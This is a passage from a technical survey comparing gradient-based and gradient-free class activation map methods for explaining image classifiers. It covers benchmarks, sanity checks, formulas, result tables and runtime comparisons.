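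Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, with one image for each animal class. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom strip of another showing the same kind of animal. This leaves a visible seam, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal above another of the same kind. They then cropped the pictures so that the lower animal was mostly in the unseen strip.

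They measured how much of each map fell in the strip by dividing two norms:

$$\mu=\frac{\lVert L_{\text{unseen}}\rVert_2}{\lVert L\rVert_2}$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared brightness values. A score of 20% therefore means that the strip holds 4% of the squared brightness. A uniform map would score 49%, the square root of 24%. The averages and spreads, in percent, were:

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
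|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Every method with one weight per channel highlighted the unseen animal to some extent. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, which makes sense because it ignores the head.

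Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM by about 3 points on both sets. If the spreads are standard deviations across images, chance could produce a gap of roughly that size with 100 images per set. Both methods ran on the same images, so an image-by-image comparison could give a clearer answer. The gap is small compared with either method's distance from zero.

Ablation-CAM gives a weight of exactly zero to any channel that is active only in rows the head doesn't use, because removing that channel changes nothing. All of its error must therefore come from channels that are active in both the used and the unused rows, like the fur channel in the example. Score-CAM has a further source of error. The version defined in the study applies a softmax across channels, so even a channel that is active only on the unseen animal gets a positive weight.

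HiResCAM gets a perfect score but makes the opposite error, leaving blank an area that can affect the network's output. All the derivatives in the lower nine rows are zero, so its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. The lowest 24% of the image can't affect the output, but the 37% above that can, because the upper cells respond to wide areas of the image. If the network recognized an animal by its legs in that middle area, HiResCAM would show the evidence too high up or miss it. Its guarantee covers positions in the activation maps, but a position can respond to pixels far from the patch that the enlarged map assigns to it. Enlarging any CAM relies on the assumption that each position represents its assigned patch.

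Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about Grad-CAM in a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They cut the linear layer's connections to the lower half of the activation maps and set the remaining weights at random. If the network has more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the part the network can't use.

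The theorem is weaker than it sounds. With random weights, the sum over channels is as likely to be negative as positive at any position, and the final ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average must be positive whatever the image shows. Training could in principle remove this effect, so the experiment with the trained VGG-16 is stronger evidence.

### Disconnected image grids

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, created blind spots without training a new network. They started from an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game or GridPG, which arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. For the class of one photograph, the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on that photograph:

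$$\text{Score}=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{photograph}}L^+_p}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{grid}}L^+_p}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The grids contain only photographs that the network classifies with a probability of at least 0.99, so each photograph should provide strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

GridPG doesn't fully determine the right answer, because the network processes the whole grid and can use any part of it. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the network may treat the fur in one as evidence for the other breed. A map that correctly highlights both dogs then gets a poor score.

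In a stricter version, called DiFull, Rao and colleagues pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own copy of the head, so the logit for the upper left photograph cannot depend on the other three. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the lower right. A method that finds everything that looks like the class will wrongly highlight both. If it divides the map evenly between the two, it scores 0.5.

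At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. All four did worse on DiFull than on GridPG. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests from two networks to seven, including VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, and found the same pattern.

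LayerCAM was the exception among the CAM methods because, like HiResCAM, it multiplies gradients and activations position by position. The gradients are zero in the disconnected photographs, so its map is zero there too.

Testing each position separately also works without gradients. Occlusion, which covers one small square at a time and records how the score changes, did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected photograph has no effect. RISE also covers parts of the input, but it did not do well. Its random masks reveal pieces of several photographs at once, so it attributes some of the score to irrelevant pieces, and its maps were noisy for about half the grids.

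Recipro-CAM, which keeps one position at a time, should also avoid most of the problem. If the head ignores some positions, keeping any one of them gives the same probability as a set of blank activation maps. Rescaling turns this value into 0 only if no other position scores lower, so the ignored positions could keep some brightness.

DiFull is a harsh test of CAMs because it changes the classification head. An unmodified ResNet pools over the whole image, so two dogs in one photograph both raise the logit and a good map should highlight both. Rao and colleagues think the DiFull result matters in practice when a network has learned to rely on one fixed part of the image. DiFull also can't test whether a map highlights the right part of the upper left photograph. Rao and colleagues call a good score necessary but not sufficient for a faithful method.

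### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues also noticed that many published comparisons are unfair. CAMs usually explain only the head, while most methods based on pixel gradients explain the whole network. Explaining the head is easier because the last activation maps already separate objects well.

They therefore ran every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input produced noisy maps at the input, but at the last layer both were about as good as Grad-CAM on GridPG and nearly perfect on DiFull. Multiplying gradient and activation at the last layer is the same calculation as HiResCAM, so this result amounts to a successful independent test of HiResCAM.

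In GridPG, Grad-CAM's last-layer maps for VGG-11 and VGG-19 were mostly on the right photograph, while those of the other CAM methods, including the gradient-free Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, were poorly localized for about half the grids. But GridPG can penalize a correct map, so this result is weaker evidence than the results from DiFull.

CAMs depend on deep layers to separate the classes. All of them except LayerCAM failed when applied at the input, where the color channels take the place of the activation maps. Their typical GridPG score was below that of a uniform map, and they seemed to mark edges in all four photographs regardless of the class.

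Much of the visible difference between CAMs and pixel-gradient methods comes from resolution. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps from Integrated Gradients and compared their GridPG scores with those of Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring raised the rank correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG-11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18.

### Planted shapes and synthetic birds

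Domeniconi and colleagues controlled the images rather than changing the networks. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The color, size, rotation and position of each shape were random, and all six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background contained no information about the class. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly, so they must have used the shapes.

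In this test, the right map is bright on the shape and dark elsewhere. Domeniconi and colleagues scored each map by its cosine similarity to this answer, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The dark part of the answer is reliable, but the bright part is less so because a network might recognize a triangle from a single corner. If the network used only a quarter of the shape, a map that covered exactly that quarter would be faithful but would score only 0.5.

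They added a second benchmark, FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds from which researchers can remove single parts, such as the beak. Its score is the average of three measures:

- *Completeness* is how well the map captures the parts needed for the prediction.
- *Correctness* is the correlation between the importance a map assigns to each part and the change in the network's output when that part is missing.
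- *Contrastivity* is whether the map moves to the right parts when one asks about a different class.

The images are rendered by computer, so a beak can be removed without leaving a gray patch. Like other removal tests, the correctness score can still miss redundant parts.

Domeniconi and colleagues used these two benchmarks to check the usual tests. They ran ten explanation methods, including Score-CAM, on four networks and computed how well each test's scores agreed with the benchmark scores. Average Drop agreed least with both benchmarks. This weakens the case for Score-CAM, whose largest advantage over Grad-CAM in the original paper was on Average Drop.

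*AttributionLab* (2023) also found that pixel-removal tests disagreed with a designed ground truth. In one of its settings, the insertion and deletion tests both ranked Integrated Gradients first among eight methods, but it ranked seventh against the ground truth. IBA ranked second against the ground truth, seventh on insertion and eighth on deletion. Grad-CAM ranked last against the ground truth. None of the eight methods was a gradient-free CAM.

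### Score-CAM's results on ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which replaces the 1 − Average Drop term in ADCC with the removal test ROAD. HalfCAM, which gets a misleadingly high ADCC, gets a low ARCC. Unlike ROAD alone, ARCC also responds to brightness. Taking the eighth root of the Grad-CAM++ map left ROAD unchanged but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63.

On the planted shapes, ARCC agreed with the right answer better than any other test, but on FunnyBirds it was no better than ROAD. This is possibly because many of the planted shapes are very small. Any measure that rewards small bright areas, as ARCC's complexity term does, will tend to agree with the right answer on such shapes, and Average Drop, which rewards large areas, will tend to disagree. ARCC's advantage could shrink or disappear for objects that fill most of the image.

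With this caution, the ARCC scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs were as follows (higher is better):

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.24 ± 0.32 | 0.37 ± 0.27 | 0.41 ± 0.31 | 0.34 ± 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 ± 0.31 | 0.37 ± 0.29 | 0.15 ± 0.22 | 0.47 ± 0.32 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.30 | 0.30 ± 0.28 | 0.58 ± 0.28 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 ± 0.35 | 0.42 ± 0.30 | 0.28 ± 0.28 | 0.42 ± 0.34 |
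| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 ± 0.39 | 0.51 ± 0.33 | 0.28 ± 0.28 | 0.39 ± 0.31 |

Score-CAM is the only gradient-free CAM in the table. It was clearly the best on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, and the worst on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On the other two networks it was close to Grad-CAM++ and worse than the rest. No method was best on more than two networks, so the network seems to matter at least as much as whether the method uses gradients.

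The spreads are standard deviations across images. With 1,000 images, the averages are accurate to about 0.01 or 0.02, so most of the gaps are probably real. But the spreads are so wide that the method with the lower average will often do better on a particular image.

Domeniconi and colleagues scored maps taken from the end of the first stage of each network, where the activation maps are fine-grained but mostly show edges and textures. Most people use Score-CAM at the last convolutional layer, where the ranking could be different.

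Their proposed repair, RefineCAM, suggests how much the shallow layer costs. It computes a map at that layer and at each deeper one, enlarges them all to the size of the image and multiplies them:

$$L^c_{\text{refined}}=\prod_{l'\geq l}L^c_{l'}$$

RefineCAM multiplies the maps from different layers, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. This raised Score-CAM's ARCC from 0.37 to 0.54 on ResNet-18 and from 0.41 to 0.50 on Swin-Tiny, but only from 0.34 to 0.35 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. RefineCAM can't recover evidence that one of the maps missed, because a zero in any map makes the product zero.

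### Randomizing the network's weights

A more common check defines the right answer much less precisely. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and comparing the new maps with the originals. For a linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so a gradient-based explanation has to change along with the weights.

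Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ all pass a test in which VGG-16 is randomized from the top layer down. They show how the maps changed but do not measure how similar they are to the originals. From this test they conclude that Score-CAM's maps can reflect the quality of the model. They also show a map that became more focused after fine-tuning raised VGG-16's accuracy from 22.0% to 90.1%.

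Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them correctly. Grad-CAM passes and still highlights animals that have no effect on the network's output. A method that positioned its bright area according to the sum of all the weights would also pass. The test can therefore identify methods that work like edge detectors, which was its original purpose, but it can't show whether Score-CAM or Grad-CAM is more faithful.

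Failing the test is also hard to interpret, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One of their objections concerns SSIM, a standard measure of similarity between images that many versions of the test use. For two patches $A$ and $B$ in the same place, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

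where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor almost zero. The test counts low similarity as a success, so a method that produces random noise gets one of the best possible scores. Smooth maps such as Score-CAM's are at a disadvantage compared with noisy pixel gradients.

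Another objection is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers stay intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer five times. In the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the outline of a fish stayed visible each time, and the lake and grass stayed irrelevant.

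In networks with skip connections, which pass activations around a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer may barely change the output. Binder and colleagues found that ResNet-34's logits before and after such randomization were clearly correlated. A faithful map should then stay similar, but the randomization test would give it a lower score for doing so.

This applies directly to CAMs. Randomizing only the head leaves the activation maps as they were and changes nothing but the channel weights. Suppose Score-CAM originally gave the fur and grass maps from the first section weights of 0.98 and 0.02. A random head would probably score the two masked images about equally, which changes the weights to 0.5 each:

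$$\begin{pmatrix}3.93&2.00\\0.04&0.07\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two maps still have a correlation of about 0.5, even though the randomization has erased everything the head had learned. Eigen-CAM's map wouldn't change until the randomization reached the convolutional layers.

The randomization test's results also conflict with other evidence. Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-gradient method, does badly on the test, but it clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies. They conclude only that nobody should rank or reject methods by the randomization test alone.

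Other results depend on how researchers run the test. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients failed when the comparison ignored the signs of its values and passed when the comparison kept them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task. It trained networks on images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared their maps with those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation then passed, as plain gradients did. This version is more informative than the original because it also tests whether the map lies on the object that determines the label.

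*Playing the network backward* (2026) reran the original test on 565 ImageNet images and left out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. When all layers of the convolutional networks were randomized, Grad-CAM and plain gradients were among the methods whose maps least resembled the originals. The paper adds that this sensitivity to the weights "does not imply that they are faithful".

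## How gradient-free maps compare with gradient-based ones

Grad-CAM's channel weights measure the effect of small changes to the activation maps, while Score-CAM's measure the effect of a large change to the image. Their heatmaps can therefore differ even if both are correct. Several newer gradient-based methods are also designed to capture the effect of large changes, which weakens the case for avoiding gradients.

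### Small changes, large changes and averages

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, but setting the input to 0 lowers the output by 1. Adding up the derivatives on the way from 0 to $x$ connects the two results:

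$$f(x)-f(0)=x\int_0^1 f'(tx)\,dt$$

The derivative is 1 on the first half of this path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by $x=2$ gives 1. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients use this average, so they can measure a large change with gradients alone.

With several features, the methods for measuring large changes no longer give the same results. Removal and keep-only tests change one feature at a time, while path methods usually fade all the features together. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs of 3 and 2, a straight path from zero gives all the credit to $x_2$, because it is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley values split the credit equally between the two inputs.

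The right measure depends on the question. A removal test shows the effect of removing the grass channel, and a derivative shows the effect of weakening it slightly.

### Averaging Grad-CAM along a path

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, apply the path idea to activation maps. They brighten the image in steps from black to normal, compute a map much like Grad-CAM's at each step and average the maps. If $X_t=X_b+t(X-X_b)$ is the image at point $t$ on the path from the baseline $X_b$, the heatmap is

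$$L^c=\int_0^1\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\Big[\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}(X_t)\Big]\big(A^k(X_t)-A^k(X_b)\big)\Big)dt$$

This reduces the error from saturation without removing it. The formula multiplies each gradient by the activation reached so far, which gives little weight to the start of the path, where a saturated feature has its largest gradients. In the one-ReLU example, the integral is 0.25 for the saturated feature and 0.5 for a feature with the same total effect but no saturation. The saturated feature therefore receives half the credit it should, whereas Grad-CAM would give it none.

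Integrated Grad-CAM performed only slightly better than Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2007. When Sattarzadeh and colleagues kept only the 15% of pixels with the highest values in each map, the class score on VGG-16 dropped by an average of 49.5% with Grad-CAM and 48.0% with Integrated Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the average drops were 35.8% and 34.5%.

Repairing saturation doesn't easily explain the improvement on ResNet-50. With the simple head, the logit's gradient with respect to the last activation maps is the same at every brightness, so there is no saturation to repair. Averaging the activation maps over many brightness levels may help for some other reason. Sattarzadeh and colleagues compared their method only with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, so their results don't show whether it does better than Score-CAM.

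### XGrad-CAM's two axioms

Fu and colleagues derived XGrad-CAM from two conditions. *Sensitivity* requires a channel's total contribution to the map to equal the fall in the logit when that channel is removed. *Conservation* requires the whole map to add up to the logit. With $S^c$ for the logit and $S^c_{-k}$ for the logit without channel $k$, these are

$$S^c-S^c_{-k}=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_k^cA_{ij}^k,\qquad S^c=\sum_{i,j}\sum_k\alpha_k^cA_{ij}^k$$

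One weight per channel generally can't satisfy both conditions exactly. But in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the logit is the sum of all activations times their derivatives, plus a remainder $\varepsilon$ from the bias terms:

$$S^c=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}A_{ij}^k+\varepsilon$$

Fu and colleagues ignore the remainder, along with a similar one in the sensitivity condition, and choose the weight that gives each channel its own part of this sum:

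$$\alpha_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{i',j'}A_{i'j'}^k}\,\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

XGrad-CAM's weight for a channel is the average of its derivatives, weighted by activation. Suppose a channel has activations of 4 and 1 in two cells, with derivatives of 0.5 and −1. Multiplying each activation by its derivative gives contributions of 2 and −1, which add up to 1. Grad-CAM uses the plain average of the derivatives, −0.25, so it counts the channel as evidence against the class. XGrad-CAM's weight is (4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1)/5, or 0.2, so the channel's total in the map is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which matches the sum of the contributions.

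XGrad-CAM corrects the averaging but not saturation. At $x=2$ in the one-ReLU example, the derivative is 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the remainder. Fu and colleagues found that the remainder was small on average at the last layers of five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101, but large at shallow layers. XGrad-CAM is therefore better justified at the last layer than at earlier ones.

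### LIFT-CAM and the Shapley values of channels

LIFT-CAM does address saturation by using DeepLIFT, which replaces the derivative of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from a reference state. In the one-ReLU example, as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives the correct effect of 1.

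Jung and Oh use all-zero activation maps as the reference. If $C_{ij}^k$ is the contribution that DeepLIFT assigns to one cell, the channel weights are

$$\alpha_k^c=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^k,\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k^c=S^c(A)-S^c(0)$$

One backward pass yields all the weights. They equal the Shapley values exactly if the head is linear, and approximate them otherwise.

To check the approximation on VGG-16, Jung and Oh estimated the Shapley values by adding the 512 activation maps one at a time in 10,000 random orders, which takes about five million runs of the head per image. They then compared these values with each method's channel weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

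| Method | ImageNet | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.924 | 0.918 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.908 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.441 | 0.404 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.350 | 0.327 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.157 | 0.181 |

Removing one channel at a time gives almost the same result as computing Shapley values by averaging over thousands of channel orders. The two results should differ more if much of the evidence in VGG-16's head were redundant or joint. Their similarity is further evidence that strong saturation is uncommon in the head, at least between whole channels.

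The low values for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM don't show that their weights are wrong, because a Shapley value includes how active the channel is and a gradient doesn't. In the earlier simple-head example, the two channels had learned weights of 3 and 2 but contributed 1.5 and 4 to the logit. Grad-CAM is exact there, yet the cosine similarity between the weights and the contributions is only 0.81. A fairer comparison would first multiply each gradient-based weight by the channel's total activation.

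The same objection applies to Score-CAM, but it probably explains less of the difference. Score-CAM's weight measures all the evidence in a channel's region, regardless of which channel supplied it, and the common versions have no negative weights. Such weights are unlikely to closely match the contributions of individual channels.

Maps weighted by better estimates of the Shapley values also scored better. On PASCAL VOC, the Average Drop fell from 22.9% with one random order to 17.5% with ten and 16.7% with 100. On ImageNet, it fell only from 28.2% to 27.5%. With a linear head, though, these weights count a channel's activity twice, so they aren't necessarily the right weights for a CAM even when the scores are good.

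### Second-order terms in ShapleyCAM

Cai's ShapleyCAM uses positions instead of channels as the features whose Shapley values it estimates. With a single feature $a$ and a score $U$, the Shapley value is just $U(a)-U(0)$, and one can estimate $U(0)$ from the slope and curvature at $a$:

$$U(a)-U(0)\approx\Big(U'(a)-\tfrac12\,a\,U''(a)\Big)a$$

Grad-CAM uses only the slope. For a whole layer, let $A$ be the vector of all its activations and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. ShapleyCAM replaces the gradient by

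$$W=\nabla U-\tfrac12HA$$

and averages $W$ over the positions of each channel to get the channel weight. Software can compute the product $HA$ without storing the full matrix, so the method needs only one more backward pass than Grad-CAM.

The correction can't fix saturation in a ReLU head. Such a head is piecewise linear, so the logit's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In the one-ReLU example at $x=2$, the slope and curvature are both 0, so the estimate stays at 0. ShapleyCAM and Grad-CAM are therefore identical when applied to the last activation maps of VGG-16 with the logit as the score.

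Cai uses a different score, the logit plus the log probability:

$$U=y^c+\ln p_c$$

In this score, the log probability adds a comparison with the other classes, and the logit keeps the gradient from vanishing when the network is extremely confident. The second-order term comes from the softmax and shrinks as confidence grows, which fits the tiny improvements in Cai's tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ADCC score rose from 78.64 with Grad-CAM to 78.77 with ShapleyCAM on ResNet-50, and from 78.14 to 78.25 on VGG-16. Random channel weights scored 48.77 on ResNet-50 and 46.40 on VGG-16.

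### Head-to-head results

Eshghi and colleagues warn against mixing numbers from different test protocols. Grad-CAM's Average Drop for VGG-16 on ImageNet was 66.4% in Poppi and colleagues' tests, 31.9% in Jung and Oh's and 16.9% in *Fusion-CAM*, so comparisons between methods are mainly useful within a single paper.

The next table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. The 2026 results come from *Fusion-CAM*, which used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, and 1,000 from each of four sets of leaf photographs.

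| Source and network | Images | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and Oh, VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.354 | 0.357 | 0.334 | 0.381 |
| Li and colleagues, VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.449 |
| *Fusion-CAM*, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.430 | 0.462 | 0.438 | – |
| *Fusion-CAM*, ResNet-50 | PASCAL VOC | 0.471 | 0.499 | 0.557 | – |
| *Fusion-CAM*, ResNet-50 | PlantVillage | 0.308 | 0.415 | 0.473 | – |
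| *Fusion-CAM*, ResNet-50 | Plant Leaves | 0.486 | 0.505 | 0.502 | – |
| *Fusion-CAM*, ResNet-50 | PlantK | 0.711 | 0.731 | 0.749 | – |
| *Fusion-CAM*, ResNet-50 | Apple leaves | 0.096 | 0.177 | 0.161 | – |

Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM in seven of the eight rows but beat XGrad-CAM in only three. Much of its advantage therefore disappears against XGrad-CAM, which also uses gradients but averages them differently from Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM beat the other three methods in both tests that included it.

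Score-CAM had a lower (better) Average Drop than XGrad-CAM on all six image sets in *Fusion-CAM*, as one would expect from the circularity described earlier. On ImageNet, for example, the scores were 20.1% and 22.5%. But gradient-based maps sometimes do better even on this metric. For ResNet-50 on Plant Leaves, Grad-CAM had an Average Drop of 15.7% and Score-CAM 16.8%.

Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM also depends on the network. On ImageNet, Average Drop was 16.0% for Score-CAM and 16.9% for Grad-CAM with VGG-16, but 31.0% and 48.0% with MobileNet, a small convolutional network. The MobileNet test may have used only 100 images, since every reported percentage of images with increased confidence is a whole number.

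In their tests at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Jung and Oh distinguished more clearly between keeping the highlighted part of an image and removing it. They multiplied each image by its heatmap to keep that part, and by one minus the heatmap to remove it. With a good map, keeping the part should cause a small drop and removing it a large one.

| Images | Test | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
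|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Keep (lower is better) | 31.9% | 29.9% | 29.4% |
| ImageNet | Remove (higher is better) | 30.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | Keep | 30.7% | 17.5% | 25.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | Remove | 17.4% | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| COCO | Keep | 30.7% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| COCO | Remove | 25.7% | 17.4% | 26.8% |

Score-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on all three datasets when the highlighted part was kept, but worse on all three when it was removed. A likely explanation is that Score-CAM finds regions that are enough by themselves to identify the class but misses others that also support it. Brightness can't explain the results, since a brighter map would tend to do better in both tests.

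The comparison may also depend on the version of Score-CAM. Jung and Oh measured how much of each map's brightness fell inside a box around the object, as Wang and colleagues had done in 2019 with the same network. Their results are close for Grad-CAM (47.8% and 48.1%) and Grad-CAM++ (49.1% and 49.3%), but for Score-CAM Jung and Oh report 51.1% and Wang and colleagues report 63.7%. Different images would probably have changed all three results, so it seems more likely that the two papers used different channel weights under the name Score-CAM.

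Small differences in the choice of layer can matter more than the use of gradients. In a ResNet-50, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM are identical at the final ReLU before pooling. Cai also tested the output of the last convolution, a few operations earlier, where Grad-CAM had an ADCC of 78.5 and XGrad-CAM had 66.6. XGrad-CAM divides by the channel's total activation, which can be close to zero before the ReLU because positive and negative values cancel.

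*Fusion-CAM* reports different results for the two methods on ResNet-50, so its comparison can't have used the logit's gradient at the final ReLU, where Grad-CAM is exact. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM in those tests therefore doesn't show that Score-CAM would beat the exact weights.

### Combining the two in Fusion-CAM

*Fusion-CAM* (March 2026) starts from the idea that Grad-CAM's maps are precise but incomplete, while Score-CAM's cover more of the object but blur its boundaries. It combines the two maps in three steps:

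1. Set the dimmest 10% of pixels in the Grad-CAM map to zero, to remove noise.
2. Multiply the image by each map and measure how much the class score exceeds that of a black image. Use these two confidence gains as weights to add the maps together.
3. Weight the combined map and the Score-CAM map by their own confidence gains, then merge them pixel by pixel.

If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two weighted maps in the last step, the result is

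$$L=S\,\max(L_1,L_2)+(1-S)\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2},\qquad S=1-|L_1-L_2|$$

The aim is to reinforce pixels on which the maps agree and to compromise where they don't. But the larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, so the formula simplifies to

$$L=\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}+\frac{|L_1-L_2|\,\big(1-|L_1-L_2|\big)}{2}$$

When the maps agree completely, the extra term is zero. It peaks at 0.125 when they differ by 0.5. For example, values of 0.75 and 0.25 give a fused value of 0.625 instead of their average of 0.5. The merging step is thus close to a plain average, with a slight increase where the maps partly disagree.

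On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the Average Drop was 26.3% for Grad-CAM, 20.1% for Score-CAM and 13.3% for Fusion-CAM. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps gave 18.0%, and weighting them by their confidence gains gave 15.3%. These weights come from almost the same test as Average Drop, so the metric favors the method.

On ImageNet, Fusion-CAM scored 0.479 on insertion minus deletion, slightly above Group-CAM (0.476), which masks the image with groups of channels and needs no gradients. Fusion-CAM's lead over Score-CAM was larger on ImageNet, where Score-CAM scored 0.438, than on PASCAL VOC (0.568 against 0.557). Combining the maps seems to help a little, but much less than the Average Drop suggests.

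### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional channels, but a CAM can treat each component of its patch tokens as a channel by arranging that component's values on the image grid. Each cell in the grid then corresponds less reliably to a location in the image than it would in a convolutional network. Eshghi and colleagues point out that attention carries long-range relations, so a token can contain information from distant patches.

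Some transformers, such as Swin, average the tokens and apply one linear layer. Grad-CAM is then exact for the logit at the layer just before pooling, as in a ResNet. At that layer of Swin-Tiny, Cai measured an ADCC of 75.1 for Grad-CAM, compared with 45.4 for random channel weights. But at the first normalization layer of the last block, most gradient-based methods did no better than random weights on the main measures. The head after this earlier layer includes self-attention, and Cai suggests that slopes and curvatures describe such a head poorly.

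Forward scores may have an advantage here because they don't rely on a local approximation. The ARCC results on Swin-Tiny, where Score-CAM clearly beat the gradient-based methods at an early layer, are consistent with this. But they cover only one layer of one transformer, and Score-CAM came last in the same test on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

Other vision transformers classify from a separate class token and don't use the final patch tokens. The gradient with respect to those patch tokens is zero, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map and the user has to choose an earlier layer. Score-CAM would still produce a heatmap, because it uses the patch tokens only as masks. That heatmap could look convincing even though those tokens have no effect on the output.

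### Running time

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass through the head, while Score-CAM needs 512 extra forward passes for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Measured times per image, apparently all for ResNet-50, were:

| Source | Method | Seconds | Relative to Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fusion-CAM* | Grad-CAM | 0.028 | 1 |
| *Fusion-CAM* | Group-CAM | 0.498 | 18 |
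| *Fusion-CAM* | Score-CAM | 4.036 | 144 |
| *Fusion-CAM* | Fusion-CAM | 4.219 | 151 |
| Cai | Grad-CAM | 0.036 | 1 |
| Cai | ShapleyCAM | 0.048 | 1.3 |
| Cai | Score-CAM | over 2.3 | over 64 |
| Sattarzadeh and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 0.011 | 1 |
| Sattarzadeh and colleagues | Integrated Grad-CAM, 20 steps | 0.055 | 4.8 |

Cai's figures are averages per image, calculated from total times of 30 minutes, 40 minutes and over 32 hours for 50,000 images. Score-CAM is about 60 to 150 times slower, rather than 2,048 times, probably because a graphics processor can handle many masked images at once. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found it only about eight times slower with a different network and software, so the ratio depends heavily on the setup.

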